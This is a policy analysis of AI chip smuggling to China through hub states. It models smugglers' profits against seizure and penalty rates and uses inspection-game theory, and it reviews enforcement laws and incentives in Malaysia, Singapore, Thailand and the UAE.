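According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips could resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Smugglers would break even if officers seized a third of their goods at the lower price, or half at the higher one. Individual deals vary more. One broker on Epoch AI's list reportedly sold about $180 million of hardware for $230 million, and would break even with 22% of shipments seized. Another reportedly sold about $50 million of hardware for $103 million, and would break even with about half seized.

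The mark-up also has to cover freight, brokers and warehouses. If these cost 20% of the purchase price, the break-even probability at *m* = 1.5 drops from 33% to 20%.

A smuggler may also face fines, legal costs and lost business. If these come to *f* times the purchase price, the average profit per dollar spent is (1 − *q*)*m* − 1 − *qf*, and the break-even probability becomes

*q* = (*m* − 1)/(*m* + *f*)

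| Penalty on top of the lost goods | Break-even at *m* = 1.5 | Break-even at *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 50% |
| Equal to the purchase price | 20% | 33% |
| 5 times the purchase price | 8% | 14% |
| 10 times the purchase price | 4% | 8% |

If officers seize only 1% of shipments, the penalty has to be 48.5 times the purchase price to remove the profit at *m* = 1.5, or about $14.5 million for a $300,000 server. A small front company will not pay that, but the threat of prison might deter its owner as much as a fine that large would.

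These formulas assume that a smuggler who gets caught loses the goods, which is doubtful. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on using cryptography to stop chip trafficking, observes that investigators reconstructed recent diversions from shipping and payment records months or years later. By then the smugglers had usually had time to sell the chips. A smuggler who has sold the chips keeps the revenue and faces only the later penalty. To cancel the profit, that penalty must equal the purchase price times (*m* − 1), divided by the chance of punishment. With a 25% chance, the penalty has to be twice the purchase price at *m* = 1.5 and four times at *m* = 2.

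BIS could likewise fine Applied Materials at most twice the value of the goods. Investigations after the fact could therefore deter some smugglers even if customs inspected no shipments. But Epoch AI's central guess is that only 25% of diversion is detected, and courts punish only part of that. Buyers and resellers in China have less to fear, because selling controlled chips is not illegal there.

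The mark-up can also change. If officers seize 10% of shipments and the penalty is five times the purchase price, smugglers must resell at 1.67 times that price to break even, and they can continue if buyers will pay that much. Enforcement then works rather like a tax, and the quantity smuggled falls only to the extent that buyers switch to other sources of computing power.

Smugglers may have plenty of room to absorb such a tax. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) estimated that buying through many shell companies would give Chinese users 20% less computing power per dollar, equivalent to a 25% higher price. For cloud companies acting as fronts, the loss was only 3%. The ranges were very wide (0.4% to 96% for the shell companies), and the estimates predate the large smuggling cases. But if they are roughly right, a mark-up of 1.5 to 2 includes a good deal of profit,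 and enforcement could become much stricter before smugglers gave up.

If the gap between resale prices in China and elsewhere widened after a crackdown, and fewer chips were for sale, that would suggest smuggling had become harder. A wider gap alone could just mean that Chinese demand had grown.

### When a hub state enforces

A hub government has its own calculation to make. It gains from inspecting chips if

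avoided foreign penalties + security and reputational gains > inspection costs + lost trade

The avoided penalty is the damage a foreign penalty would do, multiplied by how much enforcement lowers its probability. Suppose US import restrictions would cost a hub $2 billion, and serious enforcement would cut their probability from 10% to 5%. The avoided penalty is then $100 million. Suppose enforcement also brings $10 million in benefits to the hub's own security and reputation. If inspections cost $20 million and the hub loses $60 million in trade, enforcement leaves it $30 million better off. With $150 million in lost trade, it would be $60 million worse off.

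Training mainly lowers the cost of inspections. It can also reduce lost trade a little, because officers who recognise a restricted server quickly will delay fewer innocent shipments. If better inspections visibly reduce diversion, they may also lower the risk of a foreign penalty. But training does not change how large that penalty would be or how much the hub's government cares whether China gets the chips. It also does not replace the business the hub would lose from customers who chose it because officials there asked few questions.

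In the example with $150 million of lost trade, a training course that halved inspection costs would save $10 million, but enforcing would still leave the hub $50 million worse off. Training changes whether a hub enforces only if the hub is already close to doing so. It can still make each officer more effective in a hub that has decided to enforce. A hub that is far from enforcing may accept the course and assign its graduates to other work.

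The United States controls much of the first term. If it punishes hubs regardless of their efforts, or never punishes them, a hub avoids no penalty by enforcing. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS considers the quality of a country's controls when it decides on licences, which should give hubs a reason to improve them, provided BIS can tell real enforcement from enforcement done for show.

The model simplifies by treating a government as one decision-maker. In practice, customs pays for the inspections, the trade ministry handles shippers' complaints, and the foreign ministry deals with Washington. The hub as a whole might gain from enforcement that none of these agencies wants to fund. If that is the obstacle, a modest grant to customs could increase enforcement more than the model predicts.

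### What happens when there are several hubs

A smuggler who can choose between hubs will take the route with the lowest expected cost. The expected cost per dollar of chips is the cost of freight and middlemen plus the expected loss from seizure, *q* × (*m* + *f*). The table uses invented figures for three hubs, with *m* = 1.5 and *f* = 1.

| Route | Freight and middlemen | Chance of seizure | Expected loss from seizure | Smuggler's expected profit |
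|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub A before training | $0.10 | 4% | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| Hub A after training | $0.10 | 12% | $0.30 | $0.10 |
| Hub B | $0.15 | 4% | $0.10 | $0.25 |
| Hub C | $0.30 | 2% | $0.05 | $0.15 |

Training officers in Hub A triples the seizure rate there, and the smuggler moves to Hub B. The smuggler's profit falls by only five cents per dollar, the difference in cost between the two cheapest routes. The smuggler would already have left once Hub A's seizure rate passed 6%, so raising it further has no additional effect. To make smuggling unprofitable on every route, the seizure rate would have to reach 16% in Hub A, 14% in Hub B and 8% in Hub C.

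Stricter enforcement at one hub can still reduce total smuggling. Five cents may be enough to deter some buyers or the least efficient smugglers. Moving also takes time, because a smuggler needs new companies, bank accounts and people to trust, and someone whose contacts are all in one country may not be able to move at all. The other hubs may be unable to take much more traffic without attracting attention, since a sudden order for thousands of servers looks odd in a country with few data centres. Evidence from a seizure can also lead investigators to suppliers or brokers who use every route. If neighbouring hubs tighten enforcement at the same time, smugglers have fewer cheap alternatives.

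Grunewald and Aird tentatively ranked demand for AI chips as the most important factor in how easily smugglers could obtain them in a third country, ahead of weak rule of law, the government's leanings towards China and a shared language. They ranked busy cargo airports and container ports as most important for moving the chips on to China. Training customs officers might strengthen the rule of law somewhat, but it wouldn't change the other factors. Grunewald and Aird also point out that smugglers of other goods sometimes move them through several countries, each less secure than the last. A chip smuggler could do the same by buying in a hub with many data centres and exporting from one with few inspectors, so the two hubs would need to share records.

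Their list of likely routes had ten places. BIS now has country-wide licence rules for seven, but not for India, the Philippines or Taiwan, so the model predicts that some purchasing will move to those three if the new rule works. Growth in their chip imports would be consistent with this, but ordinary data centre construction could also cause it. A fall in seizures at Kuala Lumpur would not show whether smugglers had stopped or moved, since either would reduce seizures there.

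### Inspection games

The models so far treat the chance of seizure as fixed. In practice, officers inspect more when they expect to find something, and smugglers watch what officers do. Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which an inspector and a possible violator each act on what they expect the other to do.

In the version below, the smuggler spends 1 on chips. Opening a consignment lowers the inspector's payoff by *k*, and finding smuggled chips raises it by *r*, which could be a bonus, a promotion or political credit. Each cell gives the smuggler's payoff first.

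| | Inspector opens the consignment | Inspector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggler sends chips | −(1 + *f*), *r* − *k* | *m* − 1, 0 |
| Smuggler stays out | 0, −*k* | 0, 0 |

If *r* is larger than *k*, no fixed pair of choices is stable. Constant inspection would end the smuggling, inspectors would then stop inspecting to save money, and the smugglers would return. In the only equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the general solution. In the terms used here, inspectors open a share (*m* − 1)/(*m* + *f*) of consignments, the break-even probability from before, and smugglers violate the controls at a rate of *k*/*r*.

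In equilibrium, the penalty *f* affects only the inspection rate. If an inspection costs $500 and a find is worth $50,000 to the inspector, 1% of consignments in a suspect class contain smuggled chips. At *m* = 1.5, raising the penalty from one to five times the purchase price cuts the inspection rate from 20% to 8% but leaves the smuggling rate at 1%. Smugglers hold back at first, but inspectors then find less and turn to other work until smuggling is worthwhile again.

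This contradicts the older economics of crime. According to Spengler's summary, Gary Becker argued in 1968 that the best deterrent combines a maximum penalty with minimum effort at detection. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, replied that Becker's approach treats the police as a risk that does not respond to what people do. Tsebelis extended the argument to regulated industries and economic sanctions between countries, and concluded that the way to reduce violations is to change the inspector's payoffs.

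The game therefore makes a stronger case for training than the hub's own calculation did. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) separates the chance of an inspection from the chance that the inspector catches the violator. If officers recognise restricted chips with probability *d*, the smuggling rate becomes *k*/(*dr*). In the example, raising *d* from 50% to 90% would cut the smuggling rate from 2% to about 1.1%. Cheaper inspections would also reduce smuggling. But if the reward for a find is too small to cover the cost of inspecting, inspectors never inspect and smugglers always smuggle. This could happen in a hub that gains little from seizing chips bound for China, even if its officers are highly skilled.

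Deterrence depends heavily on whether the inspector can credibly commit to a strategy in advance. In the model in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who can do so, even with a limited number of visits, keeps the other side within the law "as long as inspections remain". Higher penalties then help by lowering the inspection rate needed to deter violations. A hub could try to make this commitment by legally requiring its inspectors to open a minimum share of server exports. BIS's visiting agents cannot do the same, since everyone knows when they have left.

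Penalties also deter more in experiments than the simple game predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play as possible thieves or inspectors for 30 rounds. A theft gained 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Theory predicted that the higher penalty would leave theft at 50% and cut inspections from 83% to 20%. Instead, the higher penalty reduced both, and theft more than inspection. The players responded to each other, but less precisely than the theory assumes. Professional smugglers with millions at stake may calculate more carefully than these players did, while a customs agency may take years to reassign its staff.

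Ishikawa and Fontanari found another exception by simulating limited numbers of people who copy whoever is doing better. High penalties suppressed crime, as did penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime, while medium penalties worked worst. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty stopped mattering, and crime that started out rare tended to take over because inspectors who found nothing gave up. The simulated populations always end up all criminal or all honest, so the results can't be used as a forecast for Malaysia. But the last result does describe a real danger for a new inspection team, which may lose its budget after opening a thousand boxes and finding no servers.

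Researchers testing the central prediction would need to know how many shipments officers opened before and after a change in penalties, but customs services rarely publish these figures.

### Capacity or enforcement

Scholars have long disagreed about whether states break treaties because they are unable or unwilling to comply, and the same question applies to weak enforcement in the hubs. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states generally keep their agreements and seldom violate them deliberately. It attributes violations more often to ambiguous text, a state's lack of capacity to do what it promised, or the time that change takes.

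Capacity matters most when a treaty aims to change what private firms do. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but controlling exporters takes regulations, technical judgement, staff and money. Chayes and Chayes point out that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from the United States and West Germany, where the will and ability to stop such exports were presumably at their highest. They also cite the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Four years after its signing, only about half the members had fully met its reporting requirement. Most of the rest were developing countries, and an expert group concluded that they needed technical help.

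Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may only mean that states sign easy treaties. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes as few mistakes as before because it has switched to simpler music. They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, and the larger the punishment needed to deter it.

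In their model of two countries with 100% tariffs, if each agrees to cut its tariff by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to keep both from cheating. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. They doubted that technical assistance would remove the political rewards of cheating, although they accepted that punishment works better when violations are easy to see.

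The control of oil pollution from ships resembles the chip problem. For more than twenty years, ships largely ignored international limits on discharging oil at sea. From 1978 the rules required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could check for tanks more easily than they could detect a discharge in mid-ocean, but it was the threat of detention that gave owners a reason to install them.

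Neither theory fits chip controls exactly, because the hub states never agreed to the American rules. Chayes and Chayes base much of their case on consent, arguing that a treaty reflects states' interests to some degree because they help write it. They add that if violations are widespread, the original bargain probably did not reflect the interests of those bound by it. Their optimism about compliance therefore applies better to a hub's own strategic trade law, or to an agreement it negotiated with Washington, than to a licence rule that BIS announced.

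On their view, the hubs with the fewest trained staff and the vaguest rules should perform worst, and assistance should produce more inspections and prosecutions even if foreign pressure stays the same. On the view of Downs and colleagues, hubs should readily pass laws and attend courses, because these are a small burden, and hold back where enforcement becomes a large one. A permit rule for re-exports is fairly shallow in their sense, while regular audits of a large data centre whose owners could invest elsewhere would be much deeper. The pressure needed to keep hubs enforcing should also grow as smuggled chips become more valuable.

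A government would sensibly give a hub training and threats together, but this makes the two explanations hard to separate. Officials' actions after a find are more revealing. If they seize servers but cannot trace the owner, they may need investigators and foreign records. If they know the owner and the case does not proceed, more training is unlikely to help. Comparing chips with other contraband could also help. A customs service that regularly catches drugs in transit but not servers may lack technical knowledge, which a short course and better data could supply at little cost. If server seizures did not rise after that, and random checks showed that servers were still passing through, unwillingness would become the more likely explanation.

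## What hub states' laws and statements show about their interests

Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the UAE all say that they oppose AI chip smuggling. Such statements are easy to make, so their laws are better evidence of how much they are willing to do, especially where a government chose not to require something it could have. The three Southeast Asian hubs have not adopted the American controls as their own. The UAE has aligned itself more closely with the United States and has received better access to chips in return.

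| Hub | Strategic trade law and lead agency | AI chips on its own control list | Cargo in transit | Declared position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010; trade ministry | No, but a catch-all control applies | Covered | Does not enforce other states' unilateral controls, but tells companies to comply with them |
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act; Singapore Customs | Not merely because the US controls them | Partly covered | Does not enforce US controls; prosecutes fraud and false declarations |
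| Thailand | Trade Controls on Weapons of Mass Destruction Act 2019; Department of Foreign Trade | Current licensing covers only nuclear-related goods | Outside current licensing | Neutral between the US and China; promises action against re-exporters |
| UAE | 2021 decree-law on goods subject to non-proliferation; Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation | Unclear | Covered | Commits itself to preventing diversion of US technology |

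### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act mainly controls goods on its Strategic Items List, which need an export permit whoever the buyer is. The trade ministry (MITI) had not listed AI chips as such, so in July 2025 it turned to section 12 of the act, a catch-all control for unlisted goods. Anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that such goods will serve a "restricted activity" must notify the ministry at least 30 days before export, transshipment or transit.

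The ministry announced the new rule in much broader terms. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) states that all such shipments need a permit, effective immediately. The ministry presented the rule as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the list.

The directive that the ministry issued the same day is narrower. An exporter must give notice only if it knows or suspects that the chips will be used for a restricted activity, according to two law firms, Baker McKenzie and Donovan & Ho (*MITI directive on export transshipment and transit of advanced artificial intelligence chips*). The act defines a restricted activity as work on weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, or dealings with anyone involved in such work. After receiving the notice, the ministry decides whether to allow the shipment under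 a permit.

The directive's technical descriptions largely copy the American ones. They exclude chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 that the maker did not design or market for data centres. This exclusion does not apply to an H100, which has a total processing performance of about 16,000. The directive covers chips from any country, although the ministry's announcement mentioned only American chips.

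Suppose a Malaysian distributor wants to send twenty servers to a company in Shenzhen that is building a shopping assistant. The announcement would require a permit, but under the directive the distributor may not even have to notify the ministry, because it has no reason to suspect a link to weapons. If the buyer were a missile institute, the distributor would have to give notice on either reading. Chinese technology companies want most of their chips for commercial AI, so the rule's reach depends heavily on which reading is right.

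The chips were still unlisted a year later. In a July 2026 notice to the World Trade Organization (WTO 2026), Malaysia described the permit requirement as "non-automatic licensing", which means officials can refuse applications. This suggests that the ministry treats the permit as a general requirement. But Malaysia partly justified it by citing a United Nations resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, so the legal basis had not changed.

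### Why ministers questioned the law in November 2026

Malaysian ministers' statements about re-exporting AI chips were not entirely consistent, and they were narrower than some press reports in November 2026 suggested. Those reports gave the impression that Malaysia had no law against such re-exports. The Rakyat Post wrote that the government had admitted this, but quoted no minister saying so.

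On 12 November reporters asked Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local subsidiary. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports his reply that if the company had bought chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it. He was talking about importing and using chips, which Malaysia barely regulates. Importers need no permit, and data centres do not have to tell the government who their end users are.

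Johari did express doubt about re-exports on the same day, saying that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them without using them there. The government was examining whether existing laws could deal with this, according to *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*. Malaysiakini's Chinese-language report *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026) adds that the Digital Ministry was doing the legal work and that the question concerned chips under American restrictions.

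His own ministry was firmer the next day, pointing out that re-exporting US AI chips had required a permit since July 2025 and that giving customs false information about them was a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* reports that on 19 November the deputy minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told Parliament that the authorities were reviewing whether any re-exports had complied with Malaysian law. The official position is therefore that Malaysian law covers re-export.

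The directive's weapons test probably explains the hesitation. If a tenant sent servers to a Chinese company for commercial use, prosecutors might be unable to prove a restricted activity, and breaking an American rule is not in itself an offence in Malaysia. The permit rule also did not cover re-exports before July 2025, and Johari did not say when the ones he described took place.

Customs officers can pursue a false declaration without settling what the directive means. The servers they seized at Kuala Lumpur airport, for example, were described as ordinary parts. An exporter who honestly declared AI servers bound for a commercial buyer in Shenzhen would be much harder to prosecute.

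Since July 2025 the ministry has been reviewing whether to add the chips to the Strategic Items List, which would remove the weapons test. The delay may be ordinary bureaucracy, especially since the government planned wider amendments to the act for 2026. But the present arrangement also has a political advantage, because officials can stop a shipment that worries the US government without making the US list part of Malaysian law.

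### What Malaysia does not know about its data centres

The government now wants data centre operators to disclose their identity, site locations, electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. Johari has said he will put these duties into law, but only for chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to bring the Digital Ministry's separate Data Centre Bill to Parliament in 2027.

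Electricity use could help officials detect missing AI servers. If an operator has declared a thousand servers but draws only enough power for two hundred, the others may be in storage, waiting for a grid connection, or gone. An import count alone would show only that the servers arrived, so officials would need to repeat the count or match it against export records to learn whether they stayed.

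Finding out who uses the machines will be harder. The ministry has no details of operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and that a firm that rents out only space and power may not know who uses its tenants' computers.

Malaysia has asked Washington for a list of the firms importing advanced Nvidia chips. Johari told Parliament on 1 December that Washington could not expect Malaysia to enforce the rules without knowing the importers' names, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*. Customs would use the names to set up a register and check whether the equipment later left the country, The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports.

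This complaint is only partly fair. Malaysian customs already receives a declaration naming the importer of each server that formally enters the country. It can't easily pick out the AI servers, because they share a customs heading with laptops, but Malaysia could solve that by requiring an import permit or a separate declaration. It hasn't, presumably because it wants to keep importing servers easy for investors.

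Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, argues in Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* that many governments in the region lack institutional capacity rather than political will. Limited capacity could explain the difficulty of tracing a customer's ultimate owner through several holding companies. It explains the missing import permit and the unlisted chips less well, since the ministry could change both without hiring many more inspectors.

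### Singapore prosecutes the lie

According to the law firm Reed Smith, Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers goods with military uses, and its control list follows the multilateral regimes, in which groups of countries agree on what to control. The American AI chip controls are unilateral, so a chip doesn't need a Singaporean permit just because BIS restricts it. It might still need one if its specifications match an entry on Singapore's list.

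Prime Minister Lawrence Wong restated the policy on 24 November 2026, the day after BIS blacklisted Megaspeed. "We do not enforce America's export controls," he said, but Singapore does not want companies to use it to get around them. The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports that he was seeking a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement". That could mean more visits by American officials, but he gave no details.

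Since 8 April 2025, Singapore has required traders to declare the country of final destination for their goods. Previously they could declare the country in the consignee's address on the invoice. A company that declares Malaysia while planning to send its servers to China is now lying to Singapore Customs, whatever American law requires. Singapore can therefore act against diversion without changing its position on foreign controls.

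In 2023 a Singaporean company was fined more than S$1.1 million over sonar equipment from Norway. A manager had named an Indonesian buyer, but the real buyer was an organisation in Myanmar that Norway had already rejected twice. Prosecutors could charge an export offence because parts of the equipment were on Singapore's own control list, whereas in the Aperia cases they have had to rely mainly on fraud charges.

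A fraud case about the destination of servers requires evidence from abroad. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, asked the United States and Malaysia for information in March 2025, saying, "We have no visibility beyond our borders." By November 2026 his ministry was openly complaining that the police had asked the US Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025 to help secure Super Micro's cooperation and had received little assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026).

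The same statement shows that the two governments had shared little earlier. Singapore opened its investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025 but learned of American interest in the company only on 24 June, when BIS came to check on it, although the Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024. In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, over the suspected false declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and returned her passport. The police made that decision without all the information they had requested, though American records might not have changed it.

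Washington has not answered the complaint in any detail. The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* reports that the State Department had nothing to add and the Justice Department referred reporters to the Super Micro indictment. Prosecutors often have good reasons to hold back evidence before a trial. But Singapore has raided offices, charged suspects and asked for help, so unwillingness is unlikely to explain the gaps in its case.

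### Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam

On 30 July 2026, Thailand's Department of Foreign Trade began requiring permits to export dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The first phase covers only the export and re-export of nuclear-related goods, according to The Nation's *Thailand to tighten dual-use export rules to block WMD-related misuse*. It does not cover AI chips, which belong to other categories. Parliament passed the underlying law in 2019, so it took about seven years to start licensing even the most sensitive goods.

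Thailand has moved faster with its investment policy. In May 2026 the Board of Investment, which grants tax breaks to companies, announced that it would work with customs to check all electronics imports and exports. It would also stop giving incentives to firms that import parts, do a little assembly and export the result, The Nation reports. Much of the plan concerns false claims about where goods were made. It could expose a front company with inconsistent paperwork, but it does not require a permit to export AI servers.

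Thai officials have stated their priorities fairly openly. The board said the country must "maintain neutrality" between Washington and Beijing. In November the vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to scrutinise data centres that import high-end chips and to act against any that re-export them. She did not name the law she would use. She also said Thailand would talk to the United States "to make sure that the chips are coming", according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026).

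The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Malaysia, unlike Thailand, has made serious efforts to align with Washington. The laws partly support this, but Malaysia's permit may cover less than its announcement suggested. In 聯合新聞網's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口*, Thuntee Sukchotrat, who runs a Thai technology company, says that Thailand has the relevant agencies but that nobody has yet tested whether they can supervise chips fully.

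Indonesia has traditionally relied on separate trade, customs and nuclear rules instead of one strategic trade law. Vietnam issued a general decree on strategic trade control in October 2025.

### The UAE's bargain

The UAE has gone further than the Southeast Asian hubs in accepting American conditions. When BIS moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries in July 2026, it called the country a regional leader in strategic trade control. It also cited its export control officer there and close work with the local authorities (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). BIS published no figures on Emirati inspections or seizures to support this.

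Other motives were at least as important. In the same document, BIS praised the UAE's role in the American war against Iran. Emirati forces had carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles, which showed the White House that the UAE was a reliable ally, according to an American official cited in Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Emirati officials lobbied the White House again after the war began, pointing to the trade benefits India gained after becoming a Major Defense Partner of the United States. The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls the country's main AI company, G42, took part in a $500 million investment in a Trump family cryptocurrency business. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

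Government agencies in the UAE can now receive AI chips without a licence. The exemption also covers eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Emirati company G42 and its cloud division, Core42, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires in April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS renews it.

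EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control lawyers do not know what G42, the UAE's leading AI company, would have to do to become American. It might have to register in a US state or sell a majority stake to Americans. If Washington insists on a sale, the UAE will have to choose between controlling G42 and keeping the company's easy access to chips. Malaysia doesn't face such a stark choice, but it also hasn't received the same access.

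Other hubs can't easily copy this bargain. Malaysia could improve its inspections, but it will not fight a war alongside the United States. If the UAE earned most of its privileges through military support and investment, its example gives Malaysia little reason to expect similar privileges for better inspections.

### What the hubs stand to lose

Malaysia has approved RM385.7 billion (about $93 billion) of data centre investment since 2021, according to The Standard (2026). Approvals in the first half of 2026 came to RM95.8 billion, or 43.9% of all approved investment, compared with RM1.25 billion in all of 2021. Investors may still delay or cancel approved projects. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that only 55 of the 117 approved data centres were operating in November, although contracts to build data centres had reached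 a record RM18.2 billion so far that year.

People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Bankers told the newspaper that about half of all financing deals for new data centres had stalled by mid-November, before the new American rule took effect. YTL Power, whose parent company is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value in less than a week as investors worried about its links to Megaspeed.

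The effect on the whole economy would be smaller than these numbers suggest. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the American restrictions could reduce growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumed six months of disruption and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. Most of the money spent on an AI data centre goes to imported equipment, which adds little to national output. The losses would fall heavily on a few builders, landowners, banks and power companies, which gives them good reason to lobby.

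Thailand had 42 data centres representing about 750 billion baht ($22 billion) of investment in February 2026, and in May it approved three more projects worth 913 billion baht. OCBC, a Singaporean bank, estimated that 38.4% of the country's approved capacity was linked to China through owners, major customers or other ties, according to a Thai-language summary by Head Topics. Indonesia's data centre market was worth only about $2.8 billion in 2025, though this figure measures yearly business rather than planned investment.

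Governments in the hubs do not seem to publish what they earn from AI chips in transit. They probably earn little, because freight forwarders charge a fee for handling a server rather than a share of its value. Singapore's home affairs ministry says that the servers in its investigation passed through without entering the Singaporean market. The larger worry for a hub is delay to other cargo. If customs held every consignment of computers for a day to look for AI chips, it would delay thousands of innocent traders, and some might move to another airport.

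Hubs also have reasons to enforce the controls, because they want to protect their access to chips and their reputations. Many of the approved data centres would stand empty without Nvidia's chips. Singapore also promotes itself as a place where contracts and documents can be trusted, so a major fraud involving false end users damages that reputation as well as its chip trade. These interests give hubs a reason to stop obvious smuggling, but less reason to question a paying Chinese customer whose servers stay in the country.

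Malaysia's wider trade with the United States and China makes it reluctant to side with either. In 2025 it had a RM98 billion surplus with the United States and a RM146 billion deficit with China, according to figures Johari gave Parliament, reported in Free Malaysia Today's *ART belum diratifikasi, AS fokus perjanjian dengan negara Asean* (2026). China was its largest trading partner, with 17.7% of total trade. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has sought a common position with Singapore and Indonesia, and describes friendly relations with all countries as Malaysia's strength.

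### Who benefits and who pays

The United States expects to gain most of the security benefit from the controls. Malaysia and Thailand do not treat Chinese AI as a comparable threat, yet their officers would have to open the cargo, their ministries would have to trace the customers, and their companies would lose business from China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security pays for its own officers abroad but has very few.

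American cloud companies may gain from their exemption under the November rule. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand for data centres to shift towards these companies. That would reduce the harm to Malaysian builders, since most of the listed construction companies Kenanga covers already work mainly for American clients, but it would not help a Malaysian cloud company competing with Amazon.

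Taiwan's interests are closer to Washington's. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, so Taiwan has its own reason to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. But Taiwanese companies build many of the servers and want to sell them. Gigabyte says it had every required export permit for the rack that later turned up in Shanghai. Through licensing, Taiwan could establish that the sale to a Malaysian customer was allowed, but not what the customer would do afterwards, so tracking the rack after the sale fell to Malaysia.

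Chip sellers have different incentives. Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether it stays in Johor or someone later takes it to Shenzhen, unless Nvidia faces a penalty or loses the customer. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had supported looser export rules. Nvidia does require its cloud partners to share some customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. Before November 2026, a Malaysian partner could therefore earn almost half its income from Chinese customers with Nvidia's approval.

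Nvidia and the server builders also hold the sales records that the hubs lack. Johari wants the United States, as the producer of the chips, to vet buyers and tell Malaysia who they are, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. This division of labour is reasonable because the seller can identify the machine and its first buyer, and Malaysian customs can check whether the machine leaves the country. BIS will now get many of the names from licence applications too, so it could help Malaysia without waiting for Nvidia.

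### The hubs' objections and Washington's replies

Malaysian politicians object most strongly on grounds of sovereignty. American rules, which no Malaysian voted for, can require a licence for a sale between two Malaysian companies inside Malaysia. A trade agreement signed in October 2025 has sharpened this concern. Its Article 5.1 concerns matching American trade restrictions on third countries, and Article 5.2 alignment with US export controls. Malay Mail's *New Miti minister vows to tighten ART provisions during ratification talks* (2026) reports that in January 2026, when Malaysia had not yet ratified the agreement, Johari promised Parliament that nobody would be allowed to buy the country's sovereignty for a 19% tariff rate.

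The ministry says that nothing in the agreement can override Malaysian law, according to Malay Mail's *Reciprocal Trade Agreement does not override Malaysian laws, economic sovereignty* (2026). Washington can reply that nobody has to buy American chips and that a seller may attach conditions. Johari accepted this argument in November, when he said that data centre operators could buy the chips if they were prepared to follow the American rules, as Malaysiakini reports. By the end of that month, his ministry had told data centres using advanced chips to follow the new BIS rule.

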